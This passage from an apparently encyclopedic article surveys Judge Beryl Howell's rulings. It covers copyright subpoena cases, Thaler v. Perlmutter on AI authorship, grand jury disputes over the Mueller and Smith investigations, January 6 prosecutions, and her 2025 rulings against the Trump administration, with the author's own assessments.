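TorrentFreak presented the orders as a retreat under public criticism. Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer for Public Citizen, one of the groups that had opposed her in March, disagreed in a comment on Techdirt. He wrote that the groups had asked her to require dismissal as soon as a company learned that a user lived elsewhere, but she had given the companies months to seek settlements. His reading is more convincing because the orders left her March reasoning intact and he had no reason to defend her.

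### Should she have heard the cases?

The Washington Times argued that a former lobbyist for the record companies could not be neutral about lawsuits so similar to theirs. The federal recusal law, 28 U.S.C. 455, requires a judge to withdraw from any case in which her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", which courts assess from the viewpoint of a reasonable person who knows the facts. She must also withdraw in specific situations, for instance if she is biased against a party, has a financial interest in the case, or worked as a lawyer on the same dispute.

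None of the specific situations clearly applied. The plaintiffs were small film producers, and neither the RIAA nor Universal was a party. Some Techdirt readers pointed to her Senate work on copyright law, but the rule on former government lawyers covers work on the particular case, not help in drafting a statute.

The remaining question is whether the general standard required her to withdraw. Levy, who thought her ruling was wrong, maintained that it was not her duty to do so. He wrote that judges arrive with views formed in practice, and that former prosecutors and defense lawyers hear criminal cases all the time. The argument for withdrawal is that her lobbying was recent and her client had a direct interest in the legal questions, since a ruling for the film companies would also help record companies if they resumed suing.

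Levy has the better legal argument. If past work on one side of an issue disqualified judges, few could hear cases in the fields they know best. But the public concern was reasonable. Howell's opinion does not mention her former clients, and she could have reduced the concern by discussing them there. Once a judge discloses the facts on the record, the law also lets the parties waive an objection based only on appearances.

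### *AF Holdings* and the reversal

The same issues arose again in 2012 in *AF Holdings v. Does 1–1,058*, a suit over a pornographic film. Prenda Law, a firm that specialized in such cases, represented the plaintiff. In August, Howell again ordered internet providers to identify their customers and postponed ruling on joinder and jurisdiction.

This time she discussed the history of the DMCA. In her view, Congress had given copyright owners quick subpoenas in exchange for protecting providers from liability, and the appeals court decisions in favor of Verizon and Charter had upset that balance. She also faulted the providers for not showing what they were doing, or could do, to deter infringement on their networks.

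Techdirt called the opinion a "screed" and accused her of writing like a lobbyist. Part of its criticism was well founded. Howell wrote that a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, supported the claim that piracy cost the economy $58 billion a year. The office had only cited that estimate from an industry-backed study and concluded that the net effect was impossible to determine with any certainty. The DMCA history was also of limited use, because even if the earlier courts had misread the law, that did not show that 1,058 strangers belonged in one lawsuit in Washington.

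Howell acknowledged that other judges on her court disagreed, and she put her order on hold so that the providers could appeal at once. In May 2014 the D.C. Circuit vacated it. Judge David Tatel wrote for a unanimous panel that a company may not use subpoenas to collect names for purposes unrelated to the lawsuit. He found that AF Holdings could not have believed in good faith that it could sue most of these people in Washington, since it had sent subpoenas to providers with no customers there. He also wrote that tools for estimating an internet address's location were accurate enough to narrow the list, an argument Howell had rejected in 2011.

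The D.C. Circuit also rejected the joinder. The company's evidence covered nearly five months, and nothing indicated that the users had been sharing the film at the same time. Tatel compared the users to people who play at the same blackjack table on different days. He left open whether, under Howell's theory, a company could join users who had shared a file simultaneously.

Two of the lawyers behind Prenda, John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, later pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges, which supported the critics' suspicions. They had uploaded films to file-sharing sites to catch downloaders and lied to courts about their role. In 2019 judges sentenced Hansmeier to 14 years in prison and Steele to five. Howell did not know this in 2012, but the scheme depended on courts ordering internet providers to hand over names before examining the claims.

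### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Howell's best-known copyright decision concerned a picture of railway tracks running through an arch amid green and purple plants. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, titled it "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and attributed it to an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author, stating that it had created the picture autonomously, and claiming the copyright as the machine's owner.

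The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it had no human author. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, each time confirming that the AI had made the picture autonomously, and lost both times. He then sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter.

On August 18, 2023, Howell ruled for the Copyright Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" but does not define "author." Howell started with the word's ordinary meaning, someone who originates a creative or intellectual work, and then turned to history to decide whether an author had to be human.

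The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in order to promote progress. Howell reasoned that the purpose was to encourage people to create, and that machines need no encouragement. The 1909 copyright law gave rights to a "person", and she found no sign that Congress meant to change this in 1976. She also cited decisions that a garden shaped by nature could not be copyrighted and that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. In cases about books attributed to spirits, courts had looked for a human contribution, such as selecting and arranging the messages.

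The 1909 law is weaker support than Howell suggested, because it also counted an employer as the author of its employees' work, and the employer could be a corporation. The monkey case, as she noted, was about who may sue. Still, Thaler could not name any decision recognizing copyright in a work of nonhuman origin.

Thaler's main objection was that copyright has always adapted to new technology. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld protection for photographs, although a camera mechanically records what is in front of it. Howell agreed that the law adapts, but said that the human contribution had remained essential. The photographer in that case had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, then used the camera to carry out his idea. By Thaler's own account, no person had made such choices in creating his picture.

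In court, Thaler tried to change that account by saying he had instructed and controlled the AI, though he had repeatedly told the Copyright Office the opposite. Howell refused to consider the new account because a court reviewing an agency's decision generally looks only at the information the agency had. Her refusal decided the case, since a person who directs an AI has a much stronger claim to be an author than one who merely owns it.

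She therefore did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a work made with AI, how far the protection would extend, or how to judge originality when an AI has learned from unknown earlier works. In *Court Says No Human Author, No Copyright*, Whitney considered the result unsurprising and noted that the harder question of human authorship remained unsettled.

The D.C. Circuit unanimously affirmed the decision in March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett (2025) relied less than Howell had on the purpose of copyright and more on the details of the 1976 act. Under the act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. The act also treats machines as tools. Millett conceded that an author need not have children or even be able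 to own property, but found that the provisions together made sense only if authors were human.

Millett added that the Copyright Office had adopted the human authorship rule in 1973, so Congress presumably accepted it when it kept the word "author" three years later. This argument is stronger than Howell's reading of the 1909 law. Millett also explained more fully than Howell why corporations can hold copyright as authors. The act says that an employer is "considered the author", which she read as transferring rights in something a human had created.

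Thaler had argued that denying copyright would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Howell's point that machines need no incentive did not fully answer this, because their owners might need one. Millett replied that people can still obtain copyright in work they make with AI's help, and that any remaining problem was for Congress. She did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. She also did not decide whether Thaler could claim authorship for making and using the machine, because he had not properly preserved that argument.

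The line between using an AI and leaving the work to it is still disputed. Millett noted that the Copyright Office had refused to protect AI-generated images in a comic book even though the applicant was human. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomed her decision but predicted that its practical effect would be "thin", because applicants could name the person who used the AI.

Thaler appealed to the Supreme Court, and the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, urged it not to take the case (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The court declined the case without comment on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision. It left Millett's ruling binding on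 the federal trial court in Washington, but not on courts elsewhere.

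## Chief Judge of the Washington federal trial court, 2016–2023

Howell became chief judge in March 2016, five years after she joined the court. By law, the post goes to the longest-serving active judge who is 64 or younger, has at least a year on the court and has not been chief judge before. Four active judges had served longer, but all were over 64. Howell was 59, and she served the full seven years the law allows.

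A chief judge supervises the court's budget and clerk's office, issues court-wide orders and applies the rules for assigning cases, most of which go to judges at random. She cannot overrule her colleagues or tell them how to decide a case. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Howell also sat on the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, from 2016 to 2023.

The chief judge in Washington also handles disputes over grand jury investigations, under the court's local rules. If a witness wanted to cancel a subpoena, or a lawyer refused to answer questions about a client, Howell decided the matter, usually in a closed hearing and under seal. Because the White House, Congress and most federal departments are in the city, many of these disputes involved current or former high officials. During her term, two special counsels, prosecutors appointed from outside the normal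 chain of command for sensitive cases, used Washington grand juries to investigate Donald Trump.

### The House request for the Mueller evidence

The first special counsel, former FBI director Robert Mueller, spent 22 months investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and whether Trump had obstructed the inquiry. Attorney General William Barr released Mueller's 448-page report in April 2019 with parts blacked out, many because they revealed grand jury evidence. The first volume alone had more than 240 such redactions, according to Howell's 2019 *Memorandum Opinion Granting the Application of the Committee on the Judiciary*. Some concerned a June 2016 meeting at Trump Tower between campaign officials and a Russian lawyer.

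Mueller had accepted the Justice Department's position that it cannot prosecute a sitting president, which left impeachment as the main way to act on his findings. On July 26, 2019, the House Judiciary Committee asked Howell for the redacted passages, the transcripts and exhibits they cited, and other grand jury testimony about Trump's knowledge of several matters.

Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids grand jurors, prosecutors and court staff to reveal what happens before a grand jury, although witnesses may discuss their own testimony. Secrecy encourages witnesses to speak freely, makes it harder for suspects to flee and protects people whom the jurors never charge. Under some of the rule's exceptions, prosecutors can share evidence with other officials without a court order if they notify the court. Howell began docketing those notices in the month she became chief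 judge, and by October 2019 she had received 783, which included 16 instances of sharing with foreign governments.

Howell had previously held that judges could release grand jury material in situations the list does not cover, and in 2018 she applied that view to records from the investigation of President Bill Clinton. The D.C. Circuit rejected that view in April 2019, in *McKeever v. Barr*. The committee therefore had to use one of the listed exceptions, and it chose the one for disclosure "preliminarily to or in connection with a judicial proceeding." It had to identify a judicial proceeding, show its request was preliminary to that proceeding, and prove a "particularized need" for the material.

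The main dispute was whether a Senate impeachment trial is a judicial proceeding. The Justice Department argued that the term ordinarily means a case in court, before a neutral judge who applies general legal rules. Senators are politicians, and they can outvote the chief justice, who presides when a president is on trial. The department called his role "purely administrative."

Howell replied that courts had long read the phrase more broadly. They had allowed disclosure for disciplinary hearings of lawyers and police officers and for the Tax Court, none of which exercises the judicial power that the Constitution gives to the regular federal courts. She also noted that impeachment came from England, where the House of Lords tried the cases, and that Alexander Hamilton had described the Senate as a court when it tried impeachments. Even Representative Doug Collins, the committee's senior Republican,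 who opposed the request, agreed that an impeachment inquiry could qualify.

Her strongest support was a binding precedent, *Haldeman v. Sirica* (1974), in which the D.C. Circuit had refused to stop a judge from sending the House a grand jury's report on Watergate. The court had given little explanation, and the Justice Department disputed what the decision meant. But in *McKeever*, the case that had narrowed Howell's powers six months earlier, the D.C. Circuit had interpreted *Haldeman* as applying the judicial-proceeding exception.

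Howell next had to decide whether the committee's work was preliminary to a trial. The House had not voted to open an impeachment inquiry, but she held that no vote was necessary, since the House had begun earlier impeachments without one. The committee was also considering legislation and general oversight, but the test was its primary purpose. She found that this was to decide whether to recommend impeachment.

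The department argued that the committee should first try to get the evidence elsewhere. Howell thought this came close to farce, because the White House had openly refused to cooperate with the House's subpoenas. She accepted that members needed the grand jury testimony to check what witnesses told them and to fill gaps in Mueller's account. There was also less reason for secrecy now that his investigation was over.

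On October 25, 2019, Howell ordered the department to hand over the redacted passages and the material they cited within five days. She did not order disclosure of the other testimony but allowed the committee to request it later. The Federalist's *Judge Rules Democrats Can Get Their Hands On Special Counsel Grand Jury* (2019) called the opinion "pure politics" but conceded that she had "skillfully assembled the controlling law". Its complaint was mostly about her tone, and she did write sharply about the department. The concession matters more, because the result followed from precedents that bound her.

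The D.C. Circuit put the order on hold and then affirmed it, 2–1, in March 2020. By then the House had impeached Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, and the Senate had acquitted him. Judge Judith Rogers relied on the committee's statement that its inquiry into the Mueller evidence was continuing, as the *Appendix to Stay Application* (2020) shows. Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She would have sent the case back for Howell to decide whether the committee still needed the records after the acquittal, and she thought it had no standing to seek a court order forcing the department to produce them. Judge Thomas Griffith disagreed with her on standing because he thought grand jury records belong in the court's control, so the case was not an ordinary dispute between Congress and the executive.

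Rao's first point was strong, since Howell had weighed the need for the evidence during an impeachment inquiry that had since ended in a trial on other charges. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in July 2020 but never resolved the point. After Trump lost the election, the committee asked for a delay, and in July 2021 the Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's decision because the dispute was moot. The committee never received the evidence under Howell's order. The 2020 decision is no longer binding, though *Haldeman* still is in Washington.

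### A foreign company, Twitter and Trump's lawyer

Mueller's grand jury had also subpoenaed a company owned by a foreign government. The company argued that federal law made it immune as an arm of a foreign state, and that obeying would violate its own country's law. Howell rejected both arguments in September 2018. When the company still refused, she held it in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 for each day it failed to comply.

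The secrecy was unusual even for a grand jury case. When the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal that December, court officers cleared reporters from the whole floor. The judges upheld Howell unanimously. They reasoned that any immunity had an exception for commercial activity and were not convinced that the foreign law prohibited compliance. The Supreme Court declined to intervene. The D.C. Circuit's published opinion calls the company only "the Corporation" and its home country "Country A." News organizations later identified the company as an Egyptian state-owned bank and reported that prosecutors had been investigating whether Egyptian money reached Trump's 2016 campaign. That investigation ended without charges.

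In January 2023 Howell issued a warrant for data from Trump's Twitter account at the request of Jack Smith, the special counsel investigating Trump's efforts to stay in office after the 2020 election. She also ordered Twitter not to tell Trump about the warrant for 180 days. Twitter objected to the gag order on free-speech grounds, though not to the warrant, and withheld the data until a court ruled on its objection. On February 7, Howell gave the company until that afternoon to comply and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay, doubling each day after that. Twitter finished complying three days late and owed $350,000.

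The D.C. Circuit upheld the gag order and the fine in July 2023 and released a redacted opinion in August. It agreed with Howell that telling Trump could have endangered the investigation. Prosecutors acknowledged that her order had mistakenly listed the risk that he might flee among its reasons. Four appeals judges later objected that the process had denied Trump a chance to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, before prosecutors saw the data. In a transcript released that August, Howell asked Twitter's lawyers whether its owner, Elon Musk, wanted to "cozy up" to Trump, a remark that had no bearing on the legal question and gave her critics better evidence than the ruling did.

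Smith was also investigating the classified documents that Trump had kept at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. After a subpoena in May 2022, Trump's lawyer Evan Corcoran searched a storage room and gave the government 38 classified documents. The FBI found more than 100 others that August. Prosecutors wanted Corcoran's testimony and notes, which are normally confidential. They relied on the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege, which removes protection from communications that a client uses to commit or hide a crime, even if the lawyer knows nothing about it. Howell had applied the same exception in 2017 to a lawyer for Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman.

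In March 2023, as her term ended, news organizations reported from unnamed sources that Howell had ordered Corcoran to testify. The public had no official account of her reasoning until May 2024, when the federal court in Florida where Smith had charged Trump unsealed a redacted copy of her opinion. The opinion confirmed that she had applied the exception and found enough evidence that Trump had deliberately kept classified documents. She noted that nobody had explained how he could have missed the ones in his own bedroom. The account of the hurried appeal, with filings due overnight, still depends largely on press reports.

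Her finding required much less proof than a conviction, and she made it without a trial. Trump pleaded not guilty. The Florida judge dismissed the case in July 2024, ruling that Smith's appointment was unlawful, so the case never went to trial.

The D.C. Circuit did not uphold all of Howell's rulings in these matters. She had given Smith's team access to most of the disputed messages on the phone of Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican who had helped Trump contest the election. In September 2023 the appeals court held that she had read the constitutional protection for legislators' work too narrowly, and sent part of the case back.

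### Sealed surveillance records

In 2013 Jason Leopold, an investigative journalist, asked the court to unseal government applications for electronic surveillance in closed investigations. In these applications, the government sought the contents of emails or permission to record which numbers a telephone called, without listening to the calls. The court kept nearly all of these files secret, often long after the investigation had ended.

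Howell took over the request as chief judge, and in September 2016 she released information on about 200 applications. In February 2018 she refused to unseal more of the old files, though her award-winning work on freedom of information in the Senate had given advocates reason to expect greater disclosure. She thought that reviewing and redacting thousands of files would take too much of the court's and prosecutors' time. For future applications, she offered periodic lists of basic details, such as the number and type of requests.

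The D.C. Circuit reversed her in July 2020. Judge Merrick Garland accepted that the work of unsealing the records could affect how and when the court released them, but held that it could not justify keeping them secret forever. His reasoning is persuasive, because Howell's approach would have let the government reduce scrutiny of its surveillance by doing more of it.

### The pandemic and January 6

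Howell postponed jury trials in March 2020 and moved many hearings to video or telephone, which Congress had authorized that month for criminal cases. Federal law normally requires a criminal trial within 70 days of the indictment or first court appearance, so she issued a series of orders pausing that deadline. She let a limited number of criminal trials resume in March 2021. The delays protected jurors and staff, but some defendants waited for trial in jail.

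The court was still working through this backlog when it received the largest group of related prosecutions in its history. On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. By the end of Howell's term, prosecutors had charged about 1,000 people, and more than 500 had pleaded guilty. The court has only 15 active judgeships, though senior judges took many of the cases.

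Early on, judges had to decide whom to jail before trial. In February 2021, in the case of William Chrestman, a member of the far-right Proud Boys, Howell set out factors for distinguishing among the rioters. They included whether a defendant faced felony charges, had planned ahead, carried a weapon, coordinated with others or led them. Her colleagues were free to ignore the list, but many used it.

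She was also one of the first judges to criticize the plea offers. Prosecutors let many people who had entered the building without violence plead guilty to parading in the Capitol, a petty offense with a maximum of six months in jail. At a hearing in August 2021, Howell asked why such defendants were paying only $500 each when the government estimated the damage at about $1.5 million.

That October she sentenced Jack Griffith of Tennessee, who had pleaded guilty to the parading charge. Prosecutors described the riot as an attack on democracy and asked for three months in jail. Howell called their approach "almost schizophrenic" and said it was no wonder the public was confused about how serious the crime had been. But she gave Griffith probation with 90 days of home detention, partly because prosecutors had accepted probation for similar defendants. The government had a practical reason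 for its offers, since quick pleas in minor cases left more time for the violent ones. Howell objected that the charge capped the sentence before the judge had any say.

Trump pardoned nearly all the January 6 defendants on his first day back in office in January 2025, saying he was ending a "national injustice." Two days later, Howell dismissed the charges against two men at the government's request but rejected the claim that the prosecutions were a national injustice. She also refused to bar prosecutors from charging the men again.

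### Rulings as a senior judge

Howell's term as chief judge ended five months before she decided *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and she took senior status on February 1, 2024. Her best-known rulings since then have been against the second Trump administration.

In March 2025 Trump issued an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He suspended its employees' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review contracts with the firm and its clients. Howell blocked most of the order within a week and all of it permanently on May 2. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Howell (2025) wrote that no president had issued orders like this one before. She held that Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing the firm for its clients and views, and that the order also violated the rights to due process and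 to counsel.

The government's best argument concerns security clearances, because courts have traditionally left those decisions to the president. Howell answered that Trump had penalized everyone at the firm without assessing anyone individually. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in this and three similar cases, then decided to pursue them, and the D.C. Circuit allowed it to (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, 2026). Two Obama appointees and one Trump appointee heard the appeals on May 14 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). The same day, they heard a related dispute over the lawyer Mark Zaid's security clearance. In June, the Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief* page still listed that case as awaiting a decision.

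The immigration case began after the administration increased arrests in Washington in August 2025. Federal law lets officers make a warrantless immigration arrest only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. Four men and an immigrant-rights group, CASA, sued, saying that officers were ignoring the second condition. They submitted more than two dozen sworn statements about roughly 40 arrests, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Escobar Molina v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

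On December 2, 2025, Howell ordered officers in Washington to assess the risk of escape individually before each such arrest. They also had to write down their specific reasons and give the records to the plaintiffs' lawyers. In *How Much Say Do Trial-Level Federal Judges Have Over Immigration Arrests?*, Arthur (2025) accused her of micromanagement, citing a 1984 Supreme Court opinion that immigration officers could not be expected to write elaborate reports on every arrest. That case was about whether to exclude illegally obtained evidence from deportation hearings, so it does not settle what a judge may order after finding a pattern of unlawful arrests, but it supports his concern about the burden on officers.

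The government appealed in February 2026. In May, Howell found that it had violated her order by giving officers a memo with a faulty definition of escape risk and inadequate guidance on how to weigh a person's ties to the community. She barred officers from relying on the memo for warrantless arrests in Washington. The D.C. Circuit scheduled briefing in the appeal to end on October 14, 2026.

### The charge of partisanship

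Critics who call Howell biased against Trump cite her public remarks as well as her rulings. In November 2023, while accepting an award from a women lawyers' association, she said she and her colleagues regularly saw the effect of "big lies" when they sentenced January 6 defendants. She also cited a book by the historian Heather Cox Richardson about the danger of authoritarianism. The next month, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican and Trump ally, filed a misconduct complaint calling the speech improper for a judge. Such complaints are mostly confidential. No public sanction followed, and Howell continued to hear cases.

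Stefanik had a reasonable point about the timing. Trump was running for president and awaiting trial before another judge in Howell's courthouse. Howell did not name him, and judges may speak publicly about the law and their work, but many listeners would have understood whom she meant.

In March 2025 the Justice Department asked Howell to withdraw from the Perkins Coie case, citing her earlier rulings about Trump and her comments in court, such as her remark at the first hearing that the order sent chills down her spine. Attorney General Pam Bondi also said on television that Howell and other judges were "trying to obstruct Donald Trump's agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge limits warrantless immigration arrests across DC*.

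A request that a judge withdraw from a case normally goes to that judge, and Howell denied this one within days. She answered that the department was attacking her personally so it could blame a loss on the judge rather than its own arguments, and that this damaged trust in the courts as a whole. Supreme Court precedent supported her denial. The Court held in 1994 that a judge's rulings almost never prove bias, and that critical remarks during a case usually do not either, unless they show hostility so deep that fair judgment is impossible.
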